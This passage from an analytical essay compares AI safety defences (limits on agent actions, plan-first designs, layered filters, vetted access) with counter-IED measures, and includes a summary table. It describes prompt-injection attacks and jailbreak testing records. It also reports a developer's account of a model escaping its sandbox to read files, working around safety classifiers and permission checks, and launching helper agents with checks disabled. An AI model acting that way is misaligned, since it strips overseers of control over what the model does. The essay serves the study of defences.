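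### Limits on what a deceived model can do

A developer can defend against prompt injection by trying to detect the hidden instructions, or by assuming that some will succeed and restricting what the AI agent can do. The second approach resembles armour because it limits the damage without having to recognise the attack.

An assistant that can draft emails but not send them cannot leak a customer's files by email, even if an attacker deceives it completely. A more flexible design has the assistant write its plan from the user's request alone, before it reads anything else. An ordinary program then allows only the steps in that plan. If a web page later contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the program blocks that step because it isn't in the plan.

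This approach has the cleanest test results of any AI defence in the record, but only on a small range of tasks. Nasr and colleagues left plan-first designs out of their tests because attacks on them would certainly have failed in most scenarios. A simple program that checked answers for a known secret let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. Neither design would suit an assistant that has to change its plan as it learns more. Neither would stop a user who wants dangerous information, because in that case the harm comes from the answer itself.

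The restrictions also depend on ordinary software, which can have flaws like those that US government testers exploited in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

Capable models also sometimes get around restrictions without any attacker. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. While monitoring internal use, the company also found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting helper agents with the checks turned off. It says the model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but at a million outputs a day, that could still mean up to 100 cases daily.

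### Short records and few attackers

Some defences look durable because they are new. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but it dates from 1 September 2026, before the public had time to look for one. Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later. Anthropic also changes the filters between versions, so a good record for one version is only partial evidence about the next. For Fable 5.1, for example, it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity but began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

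Other defences look durable because few people have tried to beat them. The Warlock jammers of 2004 had a similar advantage because they were scarce. By the same calculation as for FAR.AI's 1,000 failed attacks, a filter that survives 1,000 hours of testing without a bypass could still have a bypass rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours of similar work. If the public spends 1,000 hours a week on attacks of the same quality, the filter could fail up to about three times a week.

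Armour has the best long-term record of the designs compared here, because it faced thousands of attacks over many years and still gave some protection after bombers adapted to it. Among AI defences, layered filters have faced the most determined testing. Strict limits on an agent's actions may last longer where the task allows them, but there is much less evidence of how they hold up in everyday use.

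| Design and what it acts on | Record | Main weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-frequency jammers and patches for one wording (one signature) | Perhaps a year for the Acorn | A small change gets past them | Moderate; the dates are approximate |
| Upgradable jammers (a class of attack) | Years of service, with repeated upgrades | Bombers stopped using radio | Moderate; strong on the switch to wires, weak on lives saved |
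| Armour (damage) | Explosions about as likely to hurt coalition troops in 2014 as in 2006 | Larger charges, penetrators and foot patrols | Strong for the casualty rate, moderate for armour's part in it |
| Raids on bomb networks (people) | 691 killed or captured in 18 months in Iraq | Replacements, and reliance on local informants | Weak; the surge and the tribes' change of side overlap |
| Tips from residents (people) | One extra bomb cleared for every 12 to 24 IED tips | Loss of residents' trust | Moderate; large dataset, but no experiment |
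| Layered AI filters (a class of attack) | No full bypass in 1,736 pooled hours; Fable 5 partly bypassed in brief testing before launch | Attacks that beat several layers at once | Moderate; much of it comes from developers |
| Vetted access (people) | Reportedly bypassed on the first day, in April 2026 | Stolen or shared logins | Weak; one press report of one incident |
| Limits on an agent's actions (damage) | No secrets lost in 15,000 attacks on one narrow task | Software flaws, and tasks that need more freedom | Strong for narrow tasks, weak for general use |
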